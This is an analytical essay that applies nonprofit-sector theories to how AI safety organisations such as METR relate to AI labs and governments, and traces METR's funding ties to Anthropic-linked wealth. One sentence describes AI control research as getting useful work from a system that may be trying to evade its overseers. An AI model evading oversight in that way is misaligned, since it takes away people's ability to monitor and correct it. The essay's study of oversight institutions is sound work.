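# AI Safety Organisations, Labs and Governments: Supplementing, Complementing or Opposing

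## What AI safety organisations do, and three ways they relate to labs and governments

An AI safety organisation is a body outside government and the AI industry, usually a nonprofit, whose main purpose is to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These harms range from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons to humans losing control of AI systems that pursue their own goals. AI safety organisations deal with much larger institutions, namely labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models) and governments, which may regulate labs and test or use their models. Some safety organisations do work that labs and governments neglect, some work with them under agreement, and some campaign against what they do, though many do all three in the same year.

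### Labs, government institutes and the groups outside them

The best-known labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each builds large models, sells access to them and employs its own safety researchers.

A government AI institute tests advanced models and tells officials what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, advises policymakers and gives grants to outside researchers.

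The American counterpart is smaller and less settled. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department, and began as the US AI Safety Institute before becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives the current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The Associated Press also reported that CAISSI had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and, according to two former officials, had come under informal supervision from a White House office.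 CAISSI tests models by agreement, so it needs a lab's consent much as a nonprofit does. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, and three more companies joined them in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

The field outside these institutions is small. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 on technical questions and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. Excluding teams inside labs and government bodies leaves roughly 860, some of them in university groups and small companies. These are one person's estimates, based largely on organisations' websites, and are more than a year old. They also contain at least one duplicate, since Apart Research appears twice in the technical table, once with 10 staff and once with 40.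 The figures are therefore useful mainly for showing the field's order of magnitude.

Technical research groups look for ways to make AI systems behave as intended, or to contain them when they do not. Redwood Research works on AI control, which means safely getting useful work out of a system that may be trying to evade its overseers. Evaluation groups, or third-party evaluators, test a lab's models or assess its safety practices. The best-known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit with around 35 staff. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022. According to Business Standard, its tests measure what AI systems can do when no human directs each step.

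Policy research institutes study which rules and institutions would lower the risk, and write for officials more than for engineers. The Centre for the Governance of AI, with about 40 staff, was the largest of them in McAleese's tables. Advocacy groups lobby for particular laws or decisions. ControlAI, for instance, presses legislators for binding limits on the most powerful systems. Protest groups make similar demands through demonstrations, as PauseAI does in calling for a halt to the development of more powerful models.

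Two other kinds of organisation, training programmes and grantmakers, supply the rest with people and money. MATS, for example, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, makes grants. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, it gave $22.7 million in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress.

The categories overlap. The Center for AI Safety appears in both of McAleese's tables, once for technical research and once for advocacy. More importantly, an organisation's kind of work does not determine how it relates to labs or governments. An evaluator may test a model at a lab's invitation or against its wishes, and a policy institute may draft a ministry's rules or criticise them.

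### Young's three models

Scholars of the nonprofit sector faced this problem decades ago when studying charities and the state. In 1999 Dennis Young, a nonprofit management scholar, proposed three models of how nonprofits relate to government, in a chapter of a book edited by Boris and Steuerle. All three concern public goods, which are benefits, such as clean air or public safety, that reach people whether or not they have paid for them.

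In the supplementary model, nonprofits meet demand for public goods that government leaves unmet. In the complementary model, they are government's partners and deliver services that government largely pays for. *Embeddedness of Nonprofit Organizations*, by Rymsza and Zimmer, quotes Young on the adversarial model, in which "nonprofits prod government to make changes in public policy" and hold it accountable to the public. AI safety organisations can likewise supplement, complement or oppose labs and governments.

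Rymsza and Zimmer class Young's three models as ideal types, simplified models against which to compare messier real cases. They note that a nonprofit sector can be government's partner in one policy field and its adversary in another. Young did not mean to assign each charity permanently to one model. He applied the models to the history of the United States, Britain, Israel and Japan. *Government and the Nonprofit Sector in Latin America* (Appe and Layton, 2016) summarises the results. All three relationships existed side by side in each country, their relative weight shifted over time, and the complementary one was the most prominent. *Exploring the Dimensions of Nonprofit Competition* (Derrick-Mills, 2015) likewise describes nonprofits that both partner with government and put pressure on it.

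Young's scheme has two known weaknesses. He built it for organisations that deliver services, such as care for the elderly, and it fits advocacy less well. Appe and Layton add that it leaves out co-optation, in which a government draws a nonprofit in until the nonprofit loses its autonomy. They think this is because Young had stable, wealthy democracies in mind. Osborne and McLaughlin (2003), in *Modelling government*, take a milder version of the same worry from Young himself, that if a voluntary body is valuable because it is independent, partnership puts that value at risk. Co-optation is perhaps best treated as a move from opposing to complementing rather than as a fourth role.

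Adil Najam's rival scheme sorts relationships by whether the two sides share ends and whether they share means. Sharing both gives cooperation, sharing only ends gives complementarity, sharing only means gives co-optation, and sharing neither gives confrontation. This scheme is hard to apply to AI. Labs, ministries and their critics all say they want AI to be safe, so classifying them by stated ends would put nearly everyone on the same side, and their real ends are disputed. Payments, access agreements and published demands are easier to check, which is the main reason to prefer Young's models here.

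### A second counterpart

Young's nonprofits deal with one counterpart, the state. An AI safety organisation deals with at least two, and can play a different role towards each, and towards different labs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve are labelled "Partnership". The other three, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, are labelled "No company involvement". METR is therefore doing much the same work in a complementary role towards OpenAI and a supplementary one towards DeepSeek.

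When the supplementary model is applied to a company, it needs a standard for judging what the company has left undone. Voters can hold a government to account for neglecting a public good, but a company owes its duties mainly to its owners, so it is not obvious what it has left undone when it declines to run a safety test. One could judge a lab against its own published safety policy, the law, or what a careful outsider would want. These standards give different answers, since a lab that runs every test in its policy may still omit a great deal that an outsider would want.

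The definition of complementing also changes, because labs often contribute something other than money. In Young's model, the state pays and the nonprofit does the work. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses their models for free and has had access to unreleased ones. A definition based only on payments would miss this dependence. Complementing therefore covers any work done under an agreement in which a lab or government supplies money, access or authority.

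Finally, opposition tends to involve three parties: a safety organisation, a lab and a government. A group that opposes a lab's conduct will often ask a legislature to compel the lab to change. Whether the group also opposes the government depends on what the government wants, and ministers, legislators and agencies may want different things. Labs do not always take the opposing side. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the American institute more money and support.

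### Four questions for deciding a role

**Who pays?** This question is most useful when asked about a particular piece of work, because an organisation's total budget can hide a small but important contract. The form of payment also matters. Mason (2022) explains in *Government-Nonprofit Relationships* that a contract requires the recipient to provide a service to the government, while a grant supports a public purpose without buying a service for the government itself. Gifts in kind also count. For example, MATS's *Financial Transparency* records access to OpenAI products, worth an estimated $120,000, as a donation in March 2026.

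Anyone can test a model that its developer sells to the public or offers for download. But testing an unreleased model, reading its unedited reasoning or inspecting a lab's internal incident records requires the lab's permission, which the lab can decline to renew. Outsiders may not know that a lab has given permission. For example, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) places the identity of a developer whose unreleased model is under study in its most restricted category of information.

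**Who can stop publication?** A lab's legal right to block findings matters even if the lab doesn't use it, and it can restrict even an organisation that covers its own costs. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI reviewed the report. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI could lawfully have blocked any conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information.

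**What does the organisation publicly demand, and of whom?** A demand counts as opposition when the lab or government would not otherwise do what the organisation asks. Expert testimony is a borderline case. For example, METR's president gave the US Senate written evidence on AI agent incidents in September 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Such evidence counts as opposition only if the witness presses for a step that a lab or an official resists.

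An organisation is complementing its counterpart if the counterpart gives it money or access under an agreement. It is supplementing if it receives neither and uses independent money to do what the counterpart has left undone. The fourth answer shows whether it is opposing, which it can do while also complementing or supplementing. Control over publication indicates how much weight an outsider should put on the organisation's silence, but does not by itself determine the role.

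### An invented evaluator

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator has 20 staff and gets nine-tenths of its income from foundations. A lab gives it two weeks of free access to an unreleased model and can remove confidential details from its report. A ministry pays the remaining tenth for advice on which dangerous capabilities to test for, and decides whether to publish that advice. The evaluator also uses foundation money to campaign for a bill that would require every lab to let outside testers in before it releases a model. The lab is lobbying against the bill, and the minister thinks voluntary agreements are enough.

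| Activity | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can stop publication | Public demand | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Foundations | The lab | The lab, for confidential details | None | Complementing the lab |
| Advising on tests | The ministry | The ministry | The ministry | None | Complementing the ministry |
| Campaigning for the bill | Foundations | Nobody; it uses public material | Nobody | Compulsory outside testing | Opposing the lab and the minister |

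Whether this evaluator is "independent" or "on the side of" the lab depends on the row. The answer can also change even when the evaluator's work stays the same. If a new minister adopts the bill, the campaign still opposes the lab but no longer opposes the government. If the lab ends the agreement and the evaluator buys access to the released model with foundation money, the same tests change from complementing to supplementing.

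The rows affect one another. The lab may tire of hosting a critic and withdraw access, and the evaluator, knowing this, may soften its campaign. The evaluator's strongest argument for the bill may be something it saw during the two weeks and cannot publish. The bill would also create a legal demand for the service the evaluator provides. This is a conflict of interest, a tie that could bias the evaluator's judgement or lead others to distrust it, even though it takes no money from any lab today.

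### Where the evidence comes from

Real organisations' arrangements are seldom this clear, and the evidence on them varies widely in quality. Economic and sociological theories predict when nonprofits will take up each role, but they were developed with hospitals, charities and welfare agencies in mind. Accounts, donor lists and career records show where money and people come from, but not what influence came with them. Evaluation agreements and government contracts would answer most of the four questions directly, but the full texts are often private, so the public has to rely on what one of the parties chooses to disclose. Bills and lawsuits leave a much fuller record, but only of disputes that reached a legislature or court.

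Histories of single organisations can show that a group's role changed after its funding did, but not that the funding caused the change. Experiments and statistical studies are better at isolating causes, but those on payment and pressure come from other fields, so applying their results to AI safety organisations requires a further argument. Older nonprofit fields such as nuclear safety, environmental protection and product testing provide the longest record. Their outcomes are known, though their resemblance to AI is open to dispute.

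## What theories of nonprofit behaviour predict

Young's three models describe how nonprofits relate to government, but they don't by themselves explain why one relationship replaces another. Young offered some hypotheses, which Appe and Layton list. He expected supplementary work to grow when the economy booms and government is slow to respond to a social problem, and adversarial relations to grow in times of unrest. Almost any recent year in AI would meet one of those conditions. Older theories from economics and sociology propose mechanisms, which makes it easier to say in advance what evidence would count against them.

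### Government failure: disagreement among voters

In *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (1972), the economist Burton Weisbrod tried to explain why charities supply public goods when governments can tax people to pay for them. He argued that no tax system can match each person's bill to the benefit that person gets from, say, clean air, because little is known about those benefits and people would hide them to pay less. Some voters will therefore want more of a public good than the government supplies, and others less. Under majority rule, the government supplies the amount wanted by the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ranked by how much they want.

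Voters who want less of a public good than the government provides can do little except move away or press for a change of policy. Those who want more can also set up a lower tier of government, buy a private substitute or form a nonprofit. Weisbrod's examples of private substitutes are shipboard radar in place of a lighthouse and air filters in place of clean air. In AI, a bank might hire consultants to check a model for its own purposes, which protects the bank and hardly anyone else. A nonprofit might test models for dangerous capabilities and publish the results for everyone. Weisbrod expected for-profit firms to supply private substitutes and nonprofits to supply goods that benefit everyone.

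In an invented example, five taxpayers share the cost of safety testing equally, and the government supplies the amount the median taxpayer wants. The table shows how much testing each one wants before and after an AI accident, and in a variation where everyone wants four more units than at the start.

| Case | Units wanted | Total wanted | Government supplies | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
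| Before the accident | 2, 3, 4, 8, 13 | 30 | 4 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| After the accident | 7, 8, 8, 9, 13 | 45 | 8 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Everyone wants 4 more than at the start | 6, 7, 8, 12, 17 | 50 | 8 | 4 + 9 = 13 |

The accident raises the total wanted by half, yet unmet demand falls by more than half, because the least worried taxpayers changed their minds most and opinions moved closer together. In the last row, opinions differ as much as before, and unmet demand stays at 13. In Weisbrod's model, then, the room for nonprofits depends on how much people disagree about the right amount of testing, and the average amount they want has no effect of its own.

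Nonprofit output need not equal unmet demand, however. Because published tests serve everyone, nine extra units would satisfy both of the keenest taxpayers before the accident, with the first four serving them both. But the two may not pay for all nine. Each paid a fifth of the price of a unit funded through taxes, whereas they must cover the whole price of an extra unit between them, and each would rather the other paid. Weisbrod accepted that this free-rider problem would leave nonprofits short of money, but he thought social pressure, the satisfaction of giving and the esteem of neighbours would partly make up for it.

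The model treats testing as a single quantity, though people also disagree about which dangers to test for. It also leaves out lobbyists and foreigners who bear the risk but cannot vote. Salamon and Toepler (2015), in *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation*, add that the theory is hard to test because virtually every society is diverse in some respect, so a researcher can usually find some disagreement to explain its nonprofits. Researchers can address this by measuring disagreement about AI testing itself before they look at the nonprofits. The theory then predicts that when an incident unites voters behind much more government testing, donations for the same kind of testing will fall.

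### Contract failure: trust where quality is hard to judge

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the law professor Henry Hansmann gave a different reason for nonprofits to exist. Markets work badly when buyers cannot judge what they are getting. As Grønbjerg and Smith explain in *The Changing Dynamic of Government–Nonprofit Relationships*, the problem is acute for donors, who pay for services that other people receive. The owner of a for-profit firm could skimp on the service and keep the difference. A nonprofit's board has less reason to do so because it may not pay itself the surplus, a rule economists call the non-distribution constraint. Buyers who cannot check quality should therefore prefer nonprofits.

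Safety testing seems to fit Hansmann's theory that buyers favour nonprofits when they can't judge the quality of a service, because few readers of an evaluation report can tell how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. If he is right, for-profit testers should do well where any competent outsider can rerun the test, and officials and legislators should favour nonprofits where a report depends on private access and expert judgement.

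Hansmann narrowed the claim in a 1981 reply to a critic, stressing that contract failure is much weaker for the services that nonprofits typically sell for fees than for those that donations typically support. An evaluator that charges labs would thus benefit less from being a nonprofit than one that lives on grants. The lab that commissions a test may also prefer a lenient one, a problem that most charities do not face. The non-distribution constraint stops an evaluator's board from pocketing money, but it does not stop the evaluator from pleasing a client to be hired again.

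*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further, arguing that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy and that it is a mistake to compare what nonprofit and for-profit managers stand to gain from cheating. Even if this is correct, the prediction could still hold, because it concerns what buyers believe. Officials might keep preferring nonprofit evaluators in the mistaken belief that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy.

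### Voluntary failure and third-party government

Lester Salamon, a political scientist, thought both theories missed something obvious, that the government paid for much of what American nonprofits did. Nonprofits received more of their income from government than from any other single source, according to his 1987 article, which is quoted in Bassi's *The Relationship Between Public Administration and Third Sector Organizations*. That is strange if nonprofits exist to do what a majority will not pay for.

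Salamon's explanation, which Salamon and Toepler restate, begins with the cost of getting anything started. Before a government acts, somebody has to gather information, rouse the public, persuade officials, draft a law, pass it and set up a programme. A handful of determined people can start a nonprofit without any of this. Nonprofits therefore often respond first, and then run into limits of their own, which Salamon called voluntary failure. He listed four:

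- **Insufficiency.** Donations are too small and unreliable for the size of the problem. A few foundations might pay for tests of this year's leading models but be unable to promise the same for the next ten years.
- **Particularism.** Donors favour some causes or groups and neglect others. Those who fear engineered pandemics may pay for biological tests and leave cyberattacks to someone else.
- **Paternalism.** Those who hold the money decide what the community needs, and nobody elected them.
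- **Amateurism.** Organisations that rely on volunteers and modest wages struggle to attract professionals. This applies more readily to protest groups than to technical evaluators.

Governments are strong where nonprofits are weak, since they can tax, create legal rights, set priorities by vote and impose professional standards. They also have failings, including rigidity and a shortage of specialised staff. Salamon concluded that each side has good reason to use the other. He called the result third-party government, in which the state pays private bodies to carry out public tasks and leaves them much of the discretion. This theory predicts that as governments spend more on AI safety, nonprofits in the field will grow and receive a rising share of their income from the state.

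### Why more state activity could shrink nonprofits or enlarge them

Weisbrod's theory implies that a more active state leaves nonprofits less to do, and Salamon's implies that it gives them more. The order in which the two sectors act cannot show which theory is right, because nonprofits come first in both. Grønbjerg and Smith say that government moves first in Weisbrod's theory and nonprofits in Salamon's, but Weisbrod's 1972 paper also has nonprofits coming first, because a minority wants a service before a majority does. An AI safety group that started work before any government institute existed is therefore consistent with both theories.

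Weisbrod and Salamon conflict partly because they counted contracted work differently. Weisbrod defined government provision as anything the government finances, including work it contracts out. Suppose nonprofits receive £20 million a year in donations for AI testing and nothing from the state. The government then increases its testing budget by £30 million and spends £10 million of the increase on contracts with nonprofits. Donors decide the problem is being dealt with and cut their gifts to £12 million. The nonprofits' income has risen to £22 million, as Salamon would predict. Donations have fallen by £8 million, as Weisbrod would predict, and he would count the £10 million of contracts as government provision.

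A fair test must therefore track donations and state payments separately. If donations rose while the state programme grew and voters came closer to agreement, that would count against Weisbrod. If a larger state programme left nonprofits with less money in total, because agencies hired their own testers or used companies, that would count against Salamon.

Weisbrod also left more room for partnership than Salamon and Toepler suggest when they write that his theory "delegitimizes" government support. He argued that a majority might sensibly vote to subsidise nonprofits, since the median voter also gets some value from extra supply if others bear part of the cost. In the example above, the taxpayer who wants four units at the full tax price might welcome a fifth at half price. Weisbrod's model lacks a reason for the state to hand nonprofits work it has already decided to pay for in full.

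Nonprofits may also multiply for reasons unrelated to demand. According to Salamon and Toepler, Estelle James thought that many founders of nonprofits, especially religious founders, wanted to win adherents. If AI safety groups appear mainly where committed founders are, their number could rise while voters' disagreements stay the same. Weisbrod's prediction is therefore more likely to hold for donated income than for the number of organisations.

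### Resource dependence: who controls access

Salamon thought government money did little harm to nonprofits' autonomy because each side needed the other. But he and Toepler acknowledged four dangers of partnership, which Bassi reproduces: lost independence, missions changed to fit the available funding, bureaucracy, and advocacy toned down to protect income. Such dangers are central to resource dependence theory, which applies as much to companies as to charities.

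*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) examines how outside constraints shape what organisations do. One of its case studies covers government influence over American defence contractors. According to AcaWiki's entry on the book, dependence rests on how important a resource is, how concentrated control over it is, and how much discretion its holder has over who gets it.

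An evaluator that specialises in unreleased models depends heavily on a lab's permission. The evaluator cannot do the work without it, nobody else can grant it for that model, and the lab can usually refuse without giving a reason. Foundation money may be equally important, but another donor can in principle replace it. An evaluator that takes no payment from labs, such as METR, could therefore still depend more on a lab than on its largest donor.

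Outsiders can also control an organisation through its internal politics. Organisation theorists call the groups that make its decisions the dominant coalition, and *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* explains that some of these groups have more say than others. In an evaluator, staff who maintain good relations with a lab could gain influence over what the evaluator publishes, even if nobody at the lab makes a threat.

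The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any behaviour after the fact. It can explain an evaluator's silence as an attempt to protect its access, and its criticism as an attempt to escape dependence. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) takes up Pfeffer's own worry that the theory had become little more than an attractive image. A test should therefore name the resource and rank organisations by their dependence on it in advance. For example, the theory predicts that evaluators will criticise a lab more once they have a legal right to test its models, because the lab can no longer decide whether to give them access. Labs can also depend on evaluators. A lab that needs a respected evaluator's name to reassure its customers has less power over that evaluator, so the prediction should hold best for small evaluators that a lab could easily replace.

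### How critics and their counterparts change

*The Four C's of Government Third Sector‐Government Relations* (Najam, 2000) distinguishes four relations between governments and nonprofits by whether they share ends and means. Appe and Layton note that Najam saw these relations as the product of strategy, whereas Young stressed economic and social conditions. What Young called complementary is closer to Najam's "cooperation" than to his "complementarity".

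Suppose a lab and an evaluator both favour testing before release, but the lab wants to reassure customers and ship on time, while the evaluator wants dangerous models held back. They share means but not ends, which Najam classed as co-optation. The difference in ends stays hidden while every model passes, and appears when a test result points to a costly delay. What each side decides then is better evidence of what it wants than anything it publishes about its values. If the lab releases the model anyway and the evaluator starts asking for compulsory tests, they disagree about means as well, and Najam's scheme predicts confrontation. Unlike resource dependence theory, it predicts this even if money and access have not changed.

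Sociologists of social movements have studied a slower kind of change. The classical account comes from Max Weber and Robert Michels, who studied European socialist parties before the First World War. As Zald and Ash summarised it in 1966, a movement organisation gains a secure economic and social base, successors replace its charismatic founders, and a bureaucracy emerges. The organisation then adapts to the society it set out to change and puts its own survival ahead of its original goals. This account predicts that AI campaign groups will soften their demands as they gain steady income, hire permanent staff and replace their founders.

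Zald and Ash treated this as one possible outcome among several. They argued that an organisation also responds to changes in public feeling, to rival organisations, and to its own successes and failures. A group may become more radical as it grows if its supporters are getting angrier or if rivals are recruiting them with bolder demands. If PauseAI doubled its staff and hardened its demands while public alarm was rising, that would count against Michels and fit Zald and Ash. Both accounts concern organisations that mobilise supporters, so they apply less to a technical group that never had any.

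Michels's account and resource dependence can both explain why an organisation becomes less critical, but they predict different patterns. On Michels's account, an organisation that has become established and comfortable should soften its criticism of every lab and ministry. Resource dependence predicts that an organisation that relies on a particular lab should soften its criticism of that lab only.

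### When the counterpart is a company

Most of this theory assumes that nonprofits are dealing with a state. Grønbjerg and Smith argue that research on nonprofits should also cover their relations with business, and look at each policy field separately. When nonprofits deal with an AI lab instead of a state, some of the theory's predictions change and at least one is reversed.

Suppose that the lab, rather than a median voter, decides how much testing takes place, and that three units suit its business. Before the accident, three taxpayers want more than this, by 1, 5 and 10 units, a total of 16. Afterwards, if the lab changes nothing, all five want more, by 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10 units, a total of 30. Unmet demand nearly doubles, whereas under majority rule the same accident cut it by more than half. A real lab might respond to worried customers, staff, insurers or courts, but it does not face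 elections. After an accident, safety groups should therefore find more donors for their own tests and more support for a law that compels the lab to act.

Commercial secrecy limits what those donors can buy. Weisbrod described how private employment agencies kept information about vacancies confidential, so that only their clients could use it. This was rational for the agencies but inefficient for society. A lab that tests its own model and keeps the results to itself restricts safety information in much the same way. Even a well-funded nonprofit cannot supply the missing tests if the model is unreleased and the lab refuses access. The absence of nonprofit testing in such cases therefore doesn't show that nobody wants it, and doesn't count against Weisbrod's theory. Lack of access may push safety groups to seek agreements with labs or to campaign for a legal right of access.

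Salamon's case for partnership is also weaker when the partner is a lab. A lab has the money, computing power and expert staff to make up for a nonprofit's insufficiency and amateurism, but it cannot make up for paternalism or particularism, because it has no democratic process for setting priorities and cannot turn a safety test into a public right. The partnership may even make particularism worse if the lab prefers tests that do not delay its releases.

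In Hansmann's theory, the buyer wants good quality but cannot verify it. A lab that commissions an evaluation, however, can often judge its quality fairly well, while the public, which relies on the result, cannot. For the public to benefit from a nonprofit's legal form, someone other than the lab probably has to choose the evaluator or pay for the evaluation.

### Predictions and the evidence that would count against them

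Each prediction below holds only if other things stay roughly equal. Researchers have tested several of these theories statistically in other fields, but AI safety has few organisations and a short history, so a single contrary case should weaken a prediction without refuting it.

| Theory | Prediction for AI safety organisations | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Government failure (Weisbrod) | When voters converge on wanting more government testing and get it, donations for the same testing fall | Donations rise while voters converge and the state supplies more |
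| Contract failure (Hansmann) | Officials and legislators prefer nonprofit evaluators where outsiders cannot check the work | They choose for-profit evaluators just as often for work that nobody can check |
| Voluntary failure and third-party government (Salamon) | As state spending on AI safety rises, nonprofits grow and draw a larger share of income from the state | State spending rises, but agencies use their own staff or companies and nonprofits shrink |
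| Resource dependence (Pfeffer and Salancik) | Evaluators criticise a lab more once the law guarantees them access to its models | Criticism stays the same after evaluators gain guaranteed access, even among those the lab could easily have replaced |
| Ends and means (Najam) | Partnerships turn into open conflict when the two sides come to differ over means as well as ends | Partnerships turn hostile after changes in money or access, while costly decisions reveal no change in ends or means |
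| Institutionalisation (Michels) | Campaign groups soften their demands on every lab and government as they gain steady income and replace their founders | Older, richer groups keep or harden their demands, or soften only towards the bodies that supply them |
| Movement change (Zald and Ash) | Campaign groups' demands follow public feeling and competition from rivals, whatever the groups' age | Established groups soften their demands while public alarm and pressure from bolder rivals both rise |

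## Funding and staffing records: who pays and who moves where

Outsiders can use grant databases, tax filings and staff pages to judge how far an AI safety organisation depends on any one party. These records can show who funds it, how many other donors it has and where its staff used to work. Several of the links they show are to people who own or owned shares in Anthropic, and in autumn 2026 critics used this to argue that METR is not independent of the lab.

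### The largest funders

Most published figures cover one grantmaker, not the whole field, and are two years old. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's largely machine-written page *Dustin Moskovitz*. The same page attributes a broader figure of about $63.6 million to McAleese. Both figures are best read as rough guides.

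Most of the $7 billion behind Coefficient's work has come from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. AI safety is only one of Coefficient's causes. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has given away more than $5 billion but has no staff, so the couple work closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Since late 2025 Coefficient has also run funds for particular causes, including AI safety, that other wealthy donors can join.

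The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is smaller, increased its grants from about $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could outspend all of these. Its 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in late 2025, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. A safety group that took the foundation's money while assessing OpenAI would have a direct conflict of interest.

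### Anthropic's pledged wealth

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at a combined $37.8 billion, nearly ten times its figure for everything Coefficient had ever given away. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. By November, when Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the pledges were worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares, through a scheme in which the company matches their gifts, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

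Safety groups have received little of this money yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and they may prefer to fund global health or animal welfare. The value of the pledges also depends on Anthropic's share price.

Anthropic has separately committed 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the November valuation, to a Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Unlike American nonprofit foundations, it does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that decisions would stay with the company and that "transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and to keep its equity out of lobbying and political giving. Anyone tracing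 grants from the fund to safety groups will still have to rely on what Anthropic chooses to publish.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged the problem this wealth poses for outside assessment. He led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy, which recommends that independent bodies review labs' safety claims and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. But he also wrote, as Transformer reported, that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

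### METR's income

METR's rules would bar direct gifts from these donors. It refuses money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier labs or at their direction. An earlier rule, stated in an undated appeal for funds, allowed gifts from individual lab employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

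The stricter rule has not left METR short of money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae. That is more than either figure for Coefficient's AI safety grants in 2024, and about $2 million per METR staff member. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled the sum to get an annual rate of $142 million. This could mislead, because a commitment may cover several years and the next six months may bring in much less.

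METR names many of its donors but does not disclose how much each gave. They include the Audacious Project, which provided METR's first large institutional funding, as well as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Having many donors should make METR less dependent on any one of them, but without the amounts, an outsider cannot rule out that a single donor supplied most of the $71 million.

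METR's ban on lab employees' money may also have a gap. METR lists Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation among its supporters. Both help wealthy people give to AI safety, and Transformer expects both to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. If an employee gave $10 million to a pooled fund and the fund's managers decided to pass $1 million of it to METR, the rule as worded on METR's website would not clearly exclude that donation, because the employee did not make or direct it.

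Labs give METR what it calls "significant free tokens" for using their models. Tokens are the small units of text by which labs measure and charge for use. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an organisation that refuses labs' cash but takes their tokens is not independent, since tokens are the labs' main product and METR's supply could be worth many millions of dollars. METR's funding page, unlike MATS's, gives no estimate of the tokens' value.

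METR could probably pay for its tokens out of its current income. That would make its accounts cleaner, but METR would still depend on labs' permission to test unreleased models, which is its most important dependence.

### From Anthropic shares to METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading lab host embedded evaluators (outside testers with nearly the same access as employees) and named METR as an example. Within days the writer Kevin Bass (2026) published an attack on METR's independence that drew nearly five million views on X. Protos reported the accusation without checking it.

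Bass argued that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" and cannot harm the company without risking its own funding. According to Bass, Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, the shares rose sharply, and Good Ventures is the main funder of the organisations around METR. The same money supports the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Bass accused of spreading alarm about AI and so creating demand for evaluators.

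Moskovitz has confirmed the first link, saying that the couple's Anthropic shares are all in their foundation. The size of the holding is less certain. Forbes, as summarised by Protos, found that the couple had moved a stake into an unnamed nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million by November 2025 and later estimated that it was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Bass treated this upper limit as the actual value. At the November valuation, the limit would be $12 billion if the foundation has sold nothing and new share issues have not diluted its stake.

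Bass also claimed that Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing, which does not name Anthropic because it groups private investments under general headings. If the foundation's other assets are worth roughly $10.1 billion, a $7.7 billion stake in Anthropic would be 43% of the total and a $12 billion stake 54%. The claim was probably wrong at the valuation Bass used, though Anthropic's stock market debut may since have made it true.

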